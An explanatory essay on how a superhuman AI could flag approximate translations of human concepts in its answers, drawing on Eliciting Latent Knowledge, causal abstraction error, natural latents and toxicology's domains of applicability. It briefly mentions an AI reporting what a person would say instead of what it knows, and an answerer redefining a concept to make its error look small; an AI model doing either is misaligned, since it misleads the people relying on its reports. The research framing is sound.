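# Flagging approximate translations of human concepts in a superhuman AI's answers

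## What makes a translated answer approximate?

An AI system that learns to predict the world might not divide it up the way people do. Its internal model may contain quantities that no human language has a word for, and may contain nothing that corresponds neatly to "tree" or "sick". To answer a question asked in ordinary words, the system has to translate between its concepts and human ones, and the translation may be only roughly right. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, call this difference in concepts an ontology mismatch. An ontology here is the set of things and properties a model uses to represent the world.

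One response is to have the system attach a *flag* to its answer, which is a statement of where, or how badly, the translation loses something. The system is the *answerer*, and it knows more than the people who consult it. The *asker* is the person who asks the question and acts on the reply. No experiment seems to have tested the whole arrangement yet. The groundwork is conceptual and comes partly from alignment theory and partly from philosophers who study how one scientific theory relates to its successor.

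### A map between two models

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to train an AI to report what it has worked out about events that people cannot see. Their main example is a vault holding a diamond. The owner sorts the diamond's possible locations into a few broad categories: inside the vault, in a robber's pack, or out of the country. The AI's model might instead record what occupies each point (x, y, z) in space. To answer "Where is the diamond?", an honest system would search those points for the diamond and check which of the owner's categories covers its location.

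A little notation helps with the general case. Let S be the set of histories that the asker's model can describe, where a history is a sequence of events such as a car driving off or a person falling ill. Let S′ be the same thing for the answerer. Both parties see the same observations, say a video ω, but each has its own assumptions about which histories are likely and what a camera would show in each. The *concept mapping* is a function c: S′ → S that takes every history in the answerer's terms to one in the asker's terms. The intended answer to a question q is then

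IntendedAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | ω)))

Read it from the inside out. The answerer works out from the video how probable each history s′ is, which gives P′(s′ | ω). It applies c, and now has probabilities over histories that the asker could describe. Answer is the rule by which the asker's language turns those into a reply. (A system could also skip c and say whatever a person would have said after watching the video, which is a different failure.)

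Applying c makes the reply approximate. Suppose Alice has a fever, and the answerer's model includes bacteria but the asker's does not. S′ contains many histories that differ in which bacteria live in Alice's lungs, and c maps most of them to "Alice is sick", so the asker cannot tell them apart. In some of these histories the whole household is ill within a week, and in others Alice is fine by Thursday. Sickness looks random to the asker because c discards the information about bacteria that would have made it predictable.

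A translation can also mislead when the human concept fits poorly. Say Alice carries a few unusual bacteria that will never make her ill. Neither "sick" nor "not sick" describes that very well, but c must map the history to one of them, and either choice can lead the asker to a false conclusion. *Translation loss* covers both cases, since it is information in the answerer's model that the concept mapping discards or distorts.

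Losing information in translation is often harmless. The map also drops the diamond's exact coordinates, but an owner who only wants to know whether to call the police does not need them. Christiano and colleagues discuss an AI that models the world as constantly changing fields, in which no object strictly stays the same. If someone asks it, "Is this the same chair I was sitting on a minute ago?", it ought to say yes, because the asker uses sameness to explain why the chair still looks as it did. A plain yes would be wrong if somebody had swapped the chair for a lookalike. The important test is therefore whether the asker's explanations and next inferences still hold after translation.

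All of this is a thought experiment, so it gives no evidence about how large the losses are in any working AI. Christiano and colleagues use simplified models to look for cases in which a training method would fail, and they expect real systems to be messier.

### Loss, ignorance and vagueness

An answer can also fall short for reasons unrelated to translation, most plainly ignorance. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses the discovery of Neptune as an illustration. Astronomers had inferred the planet from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus and calculated where it should be. In September 1846 Johann Galle found it with a telescope, about one degree from the calculated position. His observation gave astronomers a fact they lacked, but it didn't change what the question "Where is the planet?" meant.

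Friedl and colleagues give a workable account of what an honest system should do when it is ignorant. They define an honest answer as the value that the system's own model makes most probable, given what it has observed. To set aside ontology mismatch, they assume that the AI and its developers share one set of variables. They leave open what honesty would mean for a question about a variable that "does not map to anything in your world model". Adding a probability does not resolve this, because someone who is told "I am 80 per cent sure that Alice is sick" still doesn't learn whether "sick" was a good word for Alice's condition.

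Vagueness is a property of words, so learning more facts doesn't always remove it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science contrasts "Mary has 11 siblings" with "Mary has many siblings". Counting her siblings settles the first, but the second can stay unclear even then, because "many" doesn't specify a number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on vagueness distinguishes questions that a particular method can't settle from absolute borderline cases, which no inquiry could settle. Its example of an absolute borderline case is whether cutting one head off a two-headed man counts as decapitating him, which even perfect knowledge of the anatomy would not settle.

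Some philosophers, including Timothy Williamson, hold that a word like "tall" has a sharp boundary and that people don't know where it lies. If they are right, vagueness is a kind of ignorance. The view is controversial because it assumes there is a fact about whether a man of 180 centimetres is tall. It makes little difference to flags whether the view is correct, because measuring the man again would not settle whether he is tall in either case.

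Translation loss can occur even when a term is perfectly precise in the asker's model and the answerer is certain of every physical fact. "Mass" in Newton's mechanics is about as precise as a term can be, because every body has a mass and that mass is a number. But if someone asks for the Newtonian mass of a body moving fast enough, no number is an exact answer.

Real questions will often mix the three. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that assembles a strawberry from scratch. People have hardly ever needed to know which patterns of atoms count as a strawberry, so nobody noticed that the word was vague on this point until a new technology made it matter. But whether the object grew on a plant has a clear answer.

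"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" deliberately limits its research problem to questions whose right answer would be unambiguous to someone who understood the situation. It argues that there is a good chance this is enough for safety, because something has already gone wrong once it is unclear whether people are alive and healthy. That seems a sensible place to start for research on hidden tampering, but it depends on somebody having asked a question with a clear answer in time. It also offers little to someone who needs the answer for a more ordinary purpose, such as dosing a patient or designing a probe.

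### Bridge laws

Scientists have had to translate between mismatched models before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intertheory Relations in Physics* starts with the philosopher Ernest Nagel, who argued in the 1940s that one theory reduces to another when its laws follow logically from the other's. If the reduced theory uses terms that the other lacks, the derivation also needs *bridge laws*, which are premises that connect the two vocabularies. For example, one bridge law links the temperature of a gas to the average kinetic energy of its molecules.

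The concept mapping c is in effect a very large set of bridge laws. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction*, Nagel allowed that a bridge law might express a connection of meaning, a convention or an empirical fact, and philosophers still disagree over which it is. If a link in c is an empirical fact, an answerer can get it wrong and somebody could in principle catch the error, but if it is a convention, somebody has to choose it.

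Nagel's account does not hold exactly even in the easy cases. In Galileo's law, a body falling near the ground has constant acceleration. In Newton's theory, the pull depends on the distance to the Earth's centre, so the acceleration grows slightly as the body falls. The two contradict each other, so Galileo's law cannot be validly deduced from Newton's theory. Newton's theory does imply something very close to Galileo's law, with the acceleration changing by about 0.03 per cent over a drop of one kilometre. Nagel later accepted approximations among the premises.

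Kenneth Schaffner went further and made the correction part of the definition, requiring the newer theory to yield a corrected version of the old one. This version must resemble the original, predict better in almost all cases, and show why the original was wrong and why it worked as well as it did. A good flag would similarly explain, in brief, why a translated answer is not exactly right and why it still works as well as it does.

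Some concepts translate less accurately. Christiano and colleagues consider askers who think that miasma, or bad air, causes flu, and an AI that knows about viruses. If ten guests fall ill after a party, the AI should say that miasma was present if that is the only way the askers can explain the pattern, and that it was absent if someone poisoned the guests. This bridge law is usable but rough, because "miasma" was never a very accurate concept. Other concepts are replaced outright. Oxygen chemistry eliminated phlogiston, the substance that burning things were supposed to give off, so a question about how much phlogiston a candle releases doesn't have even an approximate answer.

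### A Newtonian asker

Newton's mechanics and special relativity make a convenient test bed, because people know both sides of the translation. Take an asker who thinks entirely in Newton's terms and puts questions about mass and energy to an answerer that uses special relativity. (The letter c now means the speed of light, as in any physics book, and the concept mapping goes by its name.) The formulas differ through a factor that depends on the speed v:

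γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²)

At everyday speeds γ is so close to 1 that nobody notices the difference. It reaches 1.005 at a tenth of the speed of light, 1.25 at 0.6c and 2.29 at 0.9c. A body with mass m₀ at rest has momentum γm₀v, where Newton has mv. Its total energy is γm₀c². Subtracting its rest energy, m₀c², leaves a kinetic energy of (γ − 1)m₀c², where Newton has ½mv².

Now ask for the mass of a one-kilogram probe at 0.6c. In Newton's model mass does several jobs at once. It is what you measure when the probe is at rest, it is momentum divided by speed, and it is twice the kinetic energy divided by the speed squared. For Newton these are one number. In relativity they come apart:

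| Speed | γ | Mass at rest | Momentum ÷ speed | 2 × kinetic energy ÷ speed² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1c | 1.005 | 1 kg | 1.005 kg | 1.008 kg |
| 0.6c | 1.25 | 1 kg | 1.25 kg | 1.39 kg |
| 0.9c | 2.29 | 1 kg | 2.29 kg | 3.20 kg |

Whichever figure in the 0.6c row the answerer gives, the asker's formulas will produce a wrong momentum, a wrong energy, or both. There is no exact answer, even though the asker's concept is precise and the answerer has all the facts.

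Even an exact figure can mislead an asker who goes on reasoning with it in the old terms. The answerer can give the probe's relativistic kinetic energy at 0.9c, about 1.16 × 10¹⁷ joules, to as many digits as the asker wants. But if the asker then puts that energy and a mass of one kilogram into ½mv² and solves for v, the result is 1.61c, which is faster than light.

The example is an easy case for flagging because one short formula connects the two theories and physicists have known it for over a century. A method that works for γ may therefore fail on harder cases. Christiano and colleagues call this kind of deep physical mismatch a useful mental picture but do not think it very likely. They worry much more about messy mismatches, where the AI's way of thinking is neither a finer nor a coarser version of the human one and may have no short explanation.

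### Three kinds of flag

Suppose the asker wants to know how much energy a barrier must absorb to stop a one-kilogram probe moving at 0.1c, and what the probe's mass is at that speed. A fully flagged reply might run:

> Your formula ½mv² gives about 4.5 × 10¹⁴ joules, which is less than 1 per cent too low. The formula is that accurate at any speed up to 0.1c, but at 0.6c its result is 28 per cent too low. The probe's mass is 1 kilogram if you mean what you would measure with the probe at rest. If you mean momentum divided by speed, it is 1.005 kilograms now and would be 1.25 kilograms at 0.6c.

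"Less than 1 per cent" is an *error bound*, a limit on how far the translated answer can be from the answer in the finer model. It lets the asker judge whether 4.5 × 10¹⁴ is accurate enough to use in building a barrier.

The sentence about speeds up to 0.1c gives a *domain of validity*, the conditions under which the error stays within a set tolerance. An asker who later plans a faster probe can see that ½mv² will no longer be accurate enough.

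The remarks on mass give two *divergent readings*. A reading is one way of making a human term precise in the answerer's vocabulary, and these two lead to different numbers. The asker should choose between them, because the asker knows what the mass is for.

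## How can the answerer bound the error of a translated answer?

For the Newtonian asker, the answerer can calculate the error by hand. Expanding γ in powers of v/c shows that at low speed ½mv² falls short of the true kinetic energy by a fraction of about ¾(v/c)². At a tenth of the speed of light, this is 0.75 per cent. The estimate becomes less accurate as speed increases, giving 27 per cent at 0.6c, where the exact shortfall is 28 per cent, and 61 per cent at 0.9c, where it is 69 per cent.

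So ¾(v/c)² is a good estimate at low speed, but it isn't an error bound, because the true shortfall is always slightly larger. The exact shortfall is

1 − (γ + 1)/(2γ²)

Since γ is never less than 1, the error can't exceed 1 − 1/γ², which equals (v/c)². This bound holds at every speed. At 0.1c it is 1 per cent, which is looser than 0.75 per cent, but the answerer can prove it.

A percentage can also hide how large an error is. For a one-kilogram probe at 0.1c, 0.75 per cent of the energy is about 3.4 × 10¹² joules, or roughly 800 tonnes of TNT, which would probably matter to whoever is building the barrier.

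All of this depends on having two formulas to subtract. Nobody has a formula for "sick", so the answerer needs a more general definition of error.

### Two routes to one outcome

One such definition comes from research on causal models, which predict the effects of changing something. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) compares a fine-grained model L with a coarse model H. A map τ (tau) takes states of L to states of H, so it serves as the concept mapping. The paper starts from an intervention, which sets a variable to a chosen value, and follows two routes to a coarse outcome.

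One route predicts and then translates: run the intervention in the fine model and apply τ to the result. The other translates and then predicts: restate the intervention in coarse terms and run the coarse model. If the coarse model is a perfect abstraction, the routes always agree. Otherwise the gap between them is the *abstraction error*:

error = the largest value of d( τ(L(u, i)), H(u′, i′) ) over all interventions i and circumstances u

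Here u′ and i′ are the coarse versions of u and i, and d is a distance between coarse outcomes. (The full definition also uses the most favourable way of translating the circumstances.) If the error is at most α, the coarse prediction is always within α of the translated fine prediction.

Their example is El Niño, the periodic warming of the equatorial Pacific. The fine model has a wind speed and a sea temperature for every point on a grid, and the winds affect the temperatures. The coarse model has one variable for the type of wind pattern and one for the type of temperature pattern, and El Niño is one of the temperature types. For a given wind pattern, predicting first means computing the temperature at every grid point and then checking whether the resulting map counts as El Niño. Translating first means sorting the wind pattern into its type and predicting El Niño from the type alone.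 Two wind patterns of the same type can affect sea temperatures differently, so the two routes sometimes disagree. Chalupka and colleagues had learned a coarse model of this sort from wind and temperature measurements in 2016, and its predictions were only approximately right.

The definition works only with a list of permissible interventions. For the probe, an intervention is "accelerate it to speed v". If the list stops at 0.1c, the relative error stays below 1 per cent. If it includes every speed below c, the error in joules has no upper bound, because the relativistic energy grows without limit while the Newtonian energy stays below ½mc².

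The map needs limits too. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, an unrestricted map can match any neural network to any algorithm. They also matched language models with random weights to an algorithm for working out who receives something in a sentence. The match scored 100 per cent on a standard test, which copies internal states from one run into another and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Since the models had learned nothing, the match came entirely from the map. An answerer that could redefine "sick" with enough ingenuity could shrink its abstraction error in the same way, so a small error means little unless the map is simple or somebody fixed it in advance.

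### Which distance, and what happens when errors chain

Beckers and colleagues leave the distance d open because people care about different things. A researcher who doesn't care about height can give errors about height a weight of zero.

*Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (Rischel and Weichwald, 2021) raises two objections to choosing a distance for this comparison. The choice requires deciding how much each coarse variable matters, but the comparison is meant to find out whether those variables are any good. And anyone who knows the purpose well enough to choose a distance could instead test the coarse model on the task itself.

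Rischel and Weichwald prefer to measure how easily the two models' predictions can be told apart. Suppose a fair coin toss decides which model an outcome is drawn from, and a guesser sees only the outcome. The *Jensen–Shannon divergence* is the average information, in bits, that the outcome gives about the toss. It is 0 if the models agree and 1 if the guesser can always tell which model was used. They take its square root, which is a proper distance, and use the worst case over interventions.

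This avoids an arbitrary choice, but I doubt it would satisfy the person with the barrier. Newton's and Einstein's theories each predict a single energy for the probe, and the two values differ. A guesser with a perfect instrument can therefore always tell which theory produced the outcome, so the distance is 1. It would also be 1 if Newton's figure were wrong by a factor of a thousand. An asker who wants an energy in joules needs the error in joules too. The information measure makes more sense when the predictions are probabilities and the answerer doesn't know what the asker will do with them.

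Rischel and Weichwald's distance is useful when translations come in a chain, say from the AI's model to a physicist's summary and then to plain English. They prove that, under this distance, the total error is at most the sum of the errors of each step. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a common measure of how far one set of predictions is from another, lacks this property. In their example of a room with two air conditioners, one simplification ignores the second machine, and a further simplification ignores the first as well. With both machines on their top setting, the KL errors of the two steps are 0.22 and 0.39, which sum to 0.61, but the total error is 1.52. The original model gives a 39 per cent chance that the temperature is above the lowest mark, and the twice-simplified model gives almost none. They also show that the KL error of each step can be arbitrarily small while the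 total is arbitrarily large. With their own distance, the errors of the two steps are 0.20 and 0.22, and the total is 0.37.

Errors measured with ordinary distances can also grow when approximations are chained. Beckers and colleagues show that when an approximation inside the fine model comes before the translation, the translation multiplies its error by a factor that depends on how much τ stretches distances. τ stretches them a great deal when the concept has a threshold. If "fever" starts at 38 degrees, an error of 0.2 degrees can change a no to a yes.

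The calculation is relative to the answerer's own model, which may be wrong. Rischel and Weichwald point out that a coarse model can even be closer to reality than the fine one it came from. If the fine model is within some distance ε of reality, the coarse model is within ε plus the abstraction error, so a flag that bounds only the translation error leaves out ε.

### Concepts that translate whatever the other model looks like

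Computing an abstraction error requires a written description of both models. The answerer may have one for its own model, but none exists for the asker's. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) look for concepts that translate well even when one side knows little about the other's model.

A *latent* is a variable, such as the bias of a coin, that a model uses to explain observations but does not observe directly. A latent *mediates* between two observations, X₁ and X₂, if neither observation helps you predict the other once you know the latent. It is *redundant* if you could work it out from either observation alone. A latent that meets both conditions is a *natural latent*. The LessWrong post *approximate natural latents have exact prices* illustrates this with two people who watch a room through cameras in opposite corners. Each person can see what is in the room from one feed,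 and the contents of the room explain why the feeds agree.

Suppose the answerer's latent Λ mediates between the observations, and the asker's concept Λ′ is redundant across them. Then Λ very nearly determines Λ′:

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

The left side is the average uncertainty, in bits, about the asker's concept Λ′ for someone who knows the answerer's latent Λ. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. On the right, ε_med measures how much of the connection between the observations is not explained by Λ, and ε_red is the most uncertainty about Λ′ that remains, on average, after seeing only one of the observations. The bound holds because Λ must account for whatever the two observations share, and this includes Λ′, since each observation alone reveals it.

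Wentworth and Lorell give a numerical example. Carol has a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1, all equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which is the side that came up more often. Then she flips it another 1,000 times. The bias mediates perfectly between the batches, so ε_med is 0. The median is almost redundant, because someone who sees only the second batch has 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the first. The theorem then implies that someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Carol's median.

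Once you know the bias, the second batch adds no information about the first median, so knowing the bias is at least as informative about that median as knowing the second batch. In this case, this lowers the bound to 0.058 bits.

Both figures are averages, so they don't show where the uncertainty is. Nearly all the 0.058 bits come from the roughly 6 per cent of coins with a bias within about 0.03 of one half. For those coins the median is close to a toss-up, and for the rest it is practically certain. "The answer is reliable unless the coin is nearly fair" would therefore be a much better flag than "0.12 bits".

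Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that the asker's concept must be a natural latent if the guarantee is to cover every mediating latent the answerer might use. Exact natural latents hardly ever occur because, as *approximate natural latents have exact prices* points out, one per cent of noise is enough to destroy them, so any practical use depends on the error terms. Wentworth and Lorell's bound also gets worse as the number of separate observations grows, so it helps to group them, for example by treating a thousand rolls of a die as two batches.

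### When the two sides expect different things

The guarantee assumes that the answerer and the asker give the same probabilities to the observations. This looks awkward for a superhuman answerer, because an answerer is worth consulting only if it predicts better than the asker.

The assumption is weak because it requires agreement on only at least one pair of observations. Two people who disagree about nearly everything in medicine can still agree on how a thermometer reading in the morning relates to one at noon. The Newtonian asker and the relativistic answerer expect almost exactly the same measurements at everyday speeds, but their expectations differ substantially at 0.6c, where the asker needs the flag. The asker and answerer would also disagree in the example of Alice's bacteria if the answerer knew that a harmless-looking cough on Monday makes a sick household on Friday much more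 likely, because the asker's model has no such link.

*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) shows that two agents can have very different natural latents even when their predictions differ only slightly. In its example, a channel carries a million bits. One agent is nearly sure that the output copies the input, and the other is nearly sure that the channel is broken and the output is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a chance of around one in a million billion. The KL divergence between their predictions is only about 50 bits, which is tiny next to a million, but the first agent's natural latent contains the whole million-bit message and the other's contains nothing.

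A commenter on the post questioned whether this is a fault. A short paper reporting a decisive experiment can change how a whole field divides up its subject, so perhaps concepts should sometimes jump after a small update. That seems right to me about learning, but it doesn't make the error bound hold, because the answerer would be like someone who has read the paper talking to an asker who hasn't.

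One of the post's partial repairs builds the latents differently, by resampling each observation given the others. In the channel example, the two agents then agree to within about 100 bits on what each value of a latent implies, though they still disagree about which values to expect. This construction also has a general bound, but the bound gets looser as the number of variables grows. For now, an answerer could use natural latents to bound its error on concepts tied to observations that both sides predict alike, but the theorem provides no bound for concepts whose use depends on the answerer's better predictions.

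### Worst case or average?

A worst-case bound covers every situation on the list, including very improbable ones. Beckers and colleagues give the example of someone who sets a room to 70 degrees Fahrenheit. In principle, one corner could be scorching and the rest frozen, with an average of 70. A worst-case error would have to count that arrangement, although any heater with a fan makes it extremely unlikely. They therefore let the modeller assign a probability to each way of carrying out an action, and weight the average error by those probabilities. They also define a version that gives the probability of an error above some size β. This version may be the most useful one for the barrier, because small errors don't matter there and a large one means a hole in the wall.

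An averaged answer can be wrong for every individual case, and it changes with the mix of cases. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2025) shows this with a health insurance example. Two plans are both "cheap", but the insurer approves a claim with probability 0.9 under one and 0.1 under the other. One company sells the first plan four times as often as the second, so the average chance of approval for its cheap-plan customers is 0.74. A second company has the opposite mix, so its average is 0.26. No cheap-plan customer of either company has a chance of 0.74 or 0.26. At the first company, one in five of these customers has a true chance 0.64 lower than the averaged answer.

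The averaged answer is still correct for someone choosing at random from a known company's cheap plans, but it becomes wrong when the mix of plans changes. Rischel and Weichwald make a similar observation about total cholesterol, which adds together two kinds with different effects on the heart. If people only ever change their total through a few diets that shift both kinds in much the same way, the total may predict well. The error goes up if they can follow any diet. An average bound should therefore be stated together with the mix of cases it averages over. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) builds this into the definition by averaging over a stated set of environments as well as interventions.

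Averages have a great practical advantage because you can estimate them by sampling. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) tested more than thirty ways of scoring a coarse explanation on ten simulated systems, including a gas, a predator–prey population and a computer chip. They knew the right coarse explanation for each system and deliberately broke it in various ways. Only their own measure, an average abstraction error, detected every kind of break, because it also disturbed the variables that the map leaves out to check that they made no difference. For Alice, this would mean varying the bacteria that "sick" leaves out and seeing whether the prediction changes.

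For most systems, about 30 sampled interventions were enough to detect a bad explanation, but these were mostly explanations that failed often. When Méloux and colleagues tried one that failed on only a fraction p of inputs, the number of tests they needed grew in proportion to 1/p. If 30 random tests reveal no errors, we can be 95 per cent confident only that errors affect fewer than about one case in ten.

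How the answerer measures error matters more than usual when it is superhuman, because people tend to ask for help when something odd has happened. Their questions may disproportionately involve unusual cases where the human concept no longer fits. An average over ordinary cases would then understate the error they face. I'd use the worst case or the chance of a serious error when a single bad answer could do great harm, and the plain average for small decisions that people make many times.

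### Bounding what the asker stands to lose

Whether an error in a translated answer matters depends on the decision the asker will use it for. Suppose the asker has several probes of equal mass and wants to know which carries the most kinetic energy. Newton's formula and Einstein's both rise with speed, so ½mv² ranks the probes correctly even at 0.9c, where its values are 69 per cent too low. But if the asker builds a barrier that can absorb exactly the Newtonian energy of a probe at 0.1c, an error of 0.75 per cent is enough to break it.

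In *Translating Neuralese*, Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017) proved an early guarantee that connects the mismatch in a listener's beliefs to the reward lost. They translated into English the lists of numbers that neural networks send each other while playing cooperative games. For each message, their translator picks the English phrase that would give a listener the most similar beliefs about what the sender saw. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and the mismatch in beliefs, measured by KL divergence, is at most D. Then a listener who gets the translation loses at most √(2D) of expected reward, compared with one who understands the original.

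The proof starts from a standard inequality, which shows that if the divergence is at most D, the two sets of beliefs differ by at most √(D/2) in the probability they give to any event. A listener with slightly wrong beliefs can therefore overrate the action it takes and underrate the best action, each by at most √(D/2). Together, these errors can make the action it takes worse than the best one by at most √(2D).

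Because the bound depends on the square root of the mismatch D, a small bound requires a much smaller D. To guarantee a loss below 0.01, D must be below 0.00005. Once D reaches 0.5, the bound is 1, which is the entire reward, so it no longer limits the loss.

Andreas and colleagues give an example in which the word that gives the listener the most accurate belief doesn't lead to the best action. A speaker has a word for "hexagon", but the listener only has words for shapes with "many" sides and shapes with "few". The listener has to pull a lever marked "large" or "small" to match the size of the shape. The hexagon is large, but "many" also covers a small shape, so the listener who hears it has to guess. The word "few" is false of a hexagon but makes the listener pull the right lever. If the shapes are equally likely, D for "many" is about 0.69 and the guarantee is empty.

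They chose the accurate word anyway, because they wanted people to understand the machine as well as cooperate with it. I think an answerer should do the same. An asker who gets "few" will draw the right conclusion about the lever, but everything else they infer from the word will be wrong, and they may want to use the hexagon for something else. A flag can deal with the lever separately by stating that the translation doesn't settle the size.

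The guarantee also assumes a rational listener, who always picks the action with the highest expected reward. In a driving game where the ideal conditions didn't hold, two networks that shared a learned language scored 1.93 on average. Andreas and colleagues also replayed human players' moves and translated their messages for a network. The score was then 1.54, compared with 1.35 for random translations, so the translator helped but left much of the gap to 1.93.

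### What a usable bound has to name

The answerer should first state which quantity the bound covers. "Accurate to 1 per cent" could refer to the probe's energy, its momentum or the thickness of the barrier, and these have different errors. The bound should also be in a unit the asker can use, which probably rules out bits of entropy for anyone outside information theory. Joules or a percentage will do for a barrier, and the chance of a wrong answer will do for "sick".

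Then come the conditions, which for an average include the mix of cases. Finally, the asker should know whether the answerer proved the bound or estimated it. The flag on the probe's energy needs only one more sentence, to say that its 1 per cent limit follows from special relativity. A flag on "sick" takes more words:

> I compared "sick" with my detailed prediction in 300 simulated cases, chosen at random from patients like those your clinic saw last year. The word never led to the wrong prediction about next week. If your patients are similar, it probably leads to a wrong one in fewer than 1 per cent of cases. I haven't tested this estimate on outbreaks.

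The 1 per cent is a 95 per cent confidence limit, and it assumes that the answerer's detailed predictions are right. A language model can also give an interval around its answer, which people can score once they learn the truth, but people can't tell from the interval alone how much of its width comes from translation.

In practice, many bounds will combine proof and estimate. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) proves that, under certain regularity conditions, the abstraction error of a learned coarse model shrinks in proportion to the score that training minimises. Someone still has to measure that score on data and check that the conditions hold. A flag based on such a theorem should include the measured score and list any unchecked conditions.

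## How can the answerer say where a concept still holds?

To find a domain of validity, the answerer works backwards from the error. It takes a tolerance t, the largest error the asker can accept, and looks for all the conditions x under which the answer to a question q stays within it:

D(q, t) = { x : error of the translated answer to q under x ≤ t }

For the Newtonian asker, the answerer can solve this exactly. Setting the shortfall in kinetic energy equal to 1 per cent gives the quadratic equation 1.98γ² − γ − 1 = 0, whose positive root is γ ≈ 1.0067. Below the corresponding speed, about 0.115c, ½mv² is always less than 1 per cent too low. Using the simpler bound (v/c)² would give a limit of 0.1c, which is safe but excludes speeds between 0.1c and about 0.115c, where the formula is still good enough.

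The limit changes with the question and the tolerance. These are the highest safe speeds, rounded down:

| What the asker wants | Within 10% | Within 1% | Within 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinetic energy | 0.363c | 0.115c | 0.036c |
| Momentum | 0.435c | 0.141c | 0.044c |

The concept ranks equally heavy probes correctly at any speed. But if the barrier's designer can accept an error of at most one tonne of TNT, the concept holds only up to about 0.019c for a one-kilogram probe and about 0.003c for a 1,000-kilogram probe. Its domain then depends on mass as well as speed.

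"Valid at everyday speeds" is therefore incomplete, because it leaves out the quantity and the accuracy. "Everyday" is also unclear for somebody who designs interstellar probes.

### How toxicologists do it

Toxicologists have a similar problem with chemicals that nobody has tested. They predict these chemicals' effects with models called quantitative structure–activity relationships (QSARs), which use a few numbers describing each molecule, such as its weight. These *descriptors* leave out most of the chemistry, much as the word "sick" leaves out the bacteria.

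In the *Principles for the Validation, for Regulatory Purposes, of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models* (2004), the OECD's member countries agreed that such a model should come with "a defined domain of applicability" when a regulator considers it. They reasoned that QSARs are reductionist, so they will inevitably be unreliable for some structures and mechanisms.

Later guidance from the OECD (2007) defines this domain as the range of chemical structures and responses for which a model makes predictions "with a given reliability". The domain has no absolute boundary. A regulator who wants more reliable predictions has to accept a narrower domain, which leaves more chemicals for which the model can't give an answer.

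In the guidance's example, the known narcotic effects of ethanol, propanol, butanol, hexanol and heptanol follow a straight line when plotted against molecular weight. Pentanol is in the domain because it belongs to the same family and its weight is between those of butanol and hexanol. Methanol is lighter than all five and octanol is heavier, so both are outside it.

With several descriptors, checking each range separately isn't enough, because a chemical can be within every range and still be unlike anything in the training set. A common alternative is *leverage*, which measures how far a chemical is from the centre of the training set, allowing for how the descriptors vary together:

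h = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x

Here x is a column containing a 1 and the new chemical's descriptors, and X has one such row for each of the n training chemicals. The number of descriptors plus one is p. The leverages of the training chemicals add up to p, so their average is p/n, and the usual cutoff is three times that, 3p/n. A model with 5 descriptors and 120 training chemicals has p = 6 and a cutoff of 18/120 = 0.15. A new chemical with a leverage of 0.2 would get a warning.

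With one descriptor, the cutoff is √5, or about 2.24, standard deviations from the training average. The OECD illustrates this with a one-descriptor model of toxicity to fish, whose 86 training chemicals give a leverage cutoff of 0.07. Six of the training chemicals and two of the eight test chemicals exceed it.

The same rule gives a cutoff of 1.2 for the five alcohols, though five compounds are far too few for this cutoff to be of much use. Methanol has a leverage of 0.87 and octanol 0.95, so both pass, although the range check excluded them. An answerer that reports "inside the domain" should therefore say how it defined the domain.

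### Inside the range, but different

Leverage can only detect unusual descriptor values. A compound with low leverage can still behave differently from the training compounds if it contains a toxic group they lack or acts by another mechanism.

An example in the OECD's guidance shows how easily this happens. Simple esters act as narcotics in fish and other aquatic organisms, and so do plain carbon chains with an added halogen atom such as chlorine. But when these two familiar parts are combined so that the halogen sits on the carbon right next to the ester's carbonyl group, the molecule reacts with large molecules in the organism and becomes drastically more toxic. Some other chemicals seem harmless until the body converts them into something else, and according to the guidance, these are usually the most difficult to identify in advance.

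A flag on "sick" could fail in the same way. If the answerer only checked whether Alice's symptoms were typical, it would not flag an ordinary cough caused by very unusual bacteria. When it can, it should use the underlying mechanism to decide where the concept stops holding. Toxicologists try to do this too, but they rely heavily on expert judgement, whereas a superhuman answerer may know the mechanism. It then has to describe the boundary to someone who doesn't know the mechanism.

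### Which actions, in which circumstances?

A domain can also be a list of actions, such as the permissible interventions used to define an abstraction error. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) makes this list part of the causal model. In one of its examples, 99 people vote on a proposition, and the campaign can run either or both of two advertisements. The coarse model divides the voters into three groups of 33 and keeps only each group's total and the winner.

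This works for questions about the advertisements, because everyone in a group is equally likely to be persuaded by them. It doesn't work for the question of what happens if voter 3 is made to vote yes. Fixing the group's total would override the other 32 votes, so the coarse model has no matching action. Similarly, "sick" may be good enough to predict what bed rest will do for Alice but not what antibiotics will do, because antibiotics act on bacteria, which "sick" doesn't specify.

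A list of actions doesn't specify the circumstances in which people take them. Many definitions of abstraction assume one fixed environment, meaning one probability distribution over the background conditions. Beckers and Halpern also define a stricter kind, a *uniform transformation*, which must hold for every such distribution. An abstraction learned from data usually can't be expected to meet that requirement.

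*Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* takes a position between the two. Its method considers every environment within a chosen radius of the one in the data. The radius is a Wasserstein distance, roughly the least effort needed to reshape one distribution into another. The method then looks for the concept mapping whose average error over the interventions is smallest in the worst of these environments. A radius of zero means trusting the data completely, and a very large one comes close to requiring the mapping to hold in all environments.

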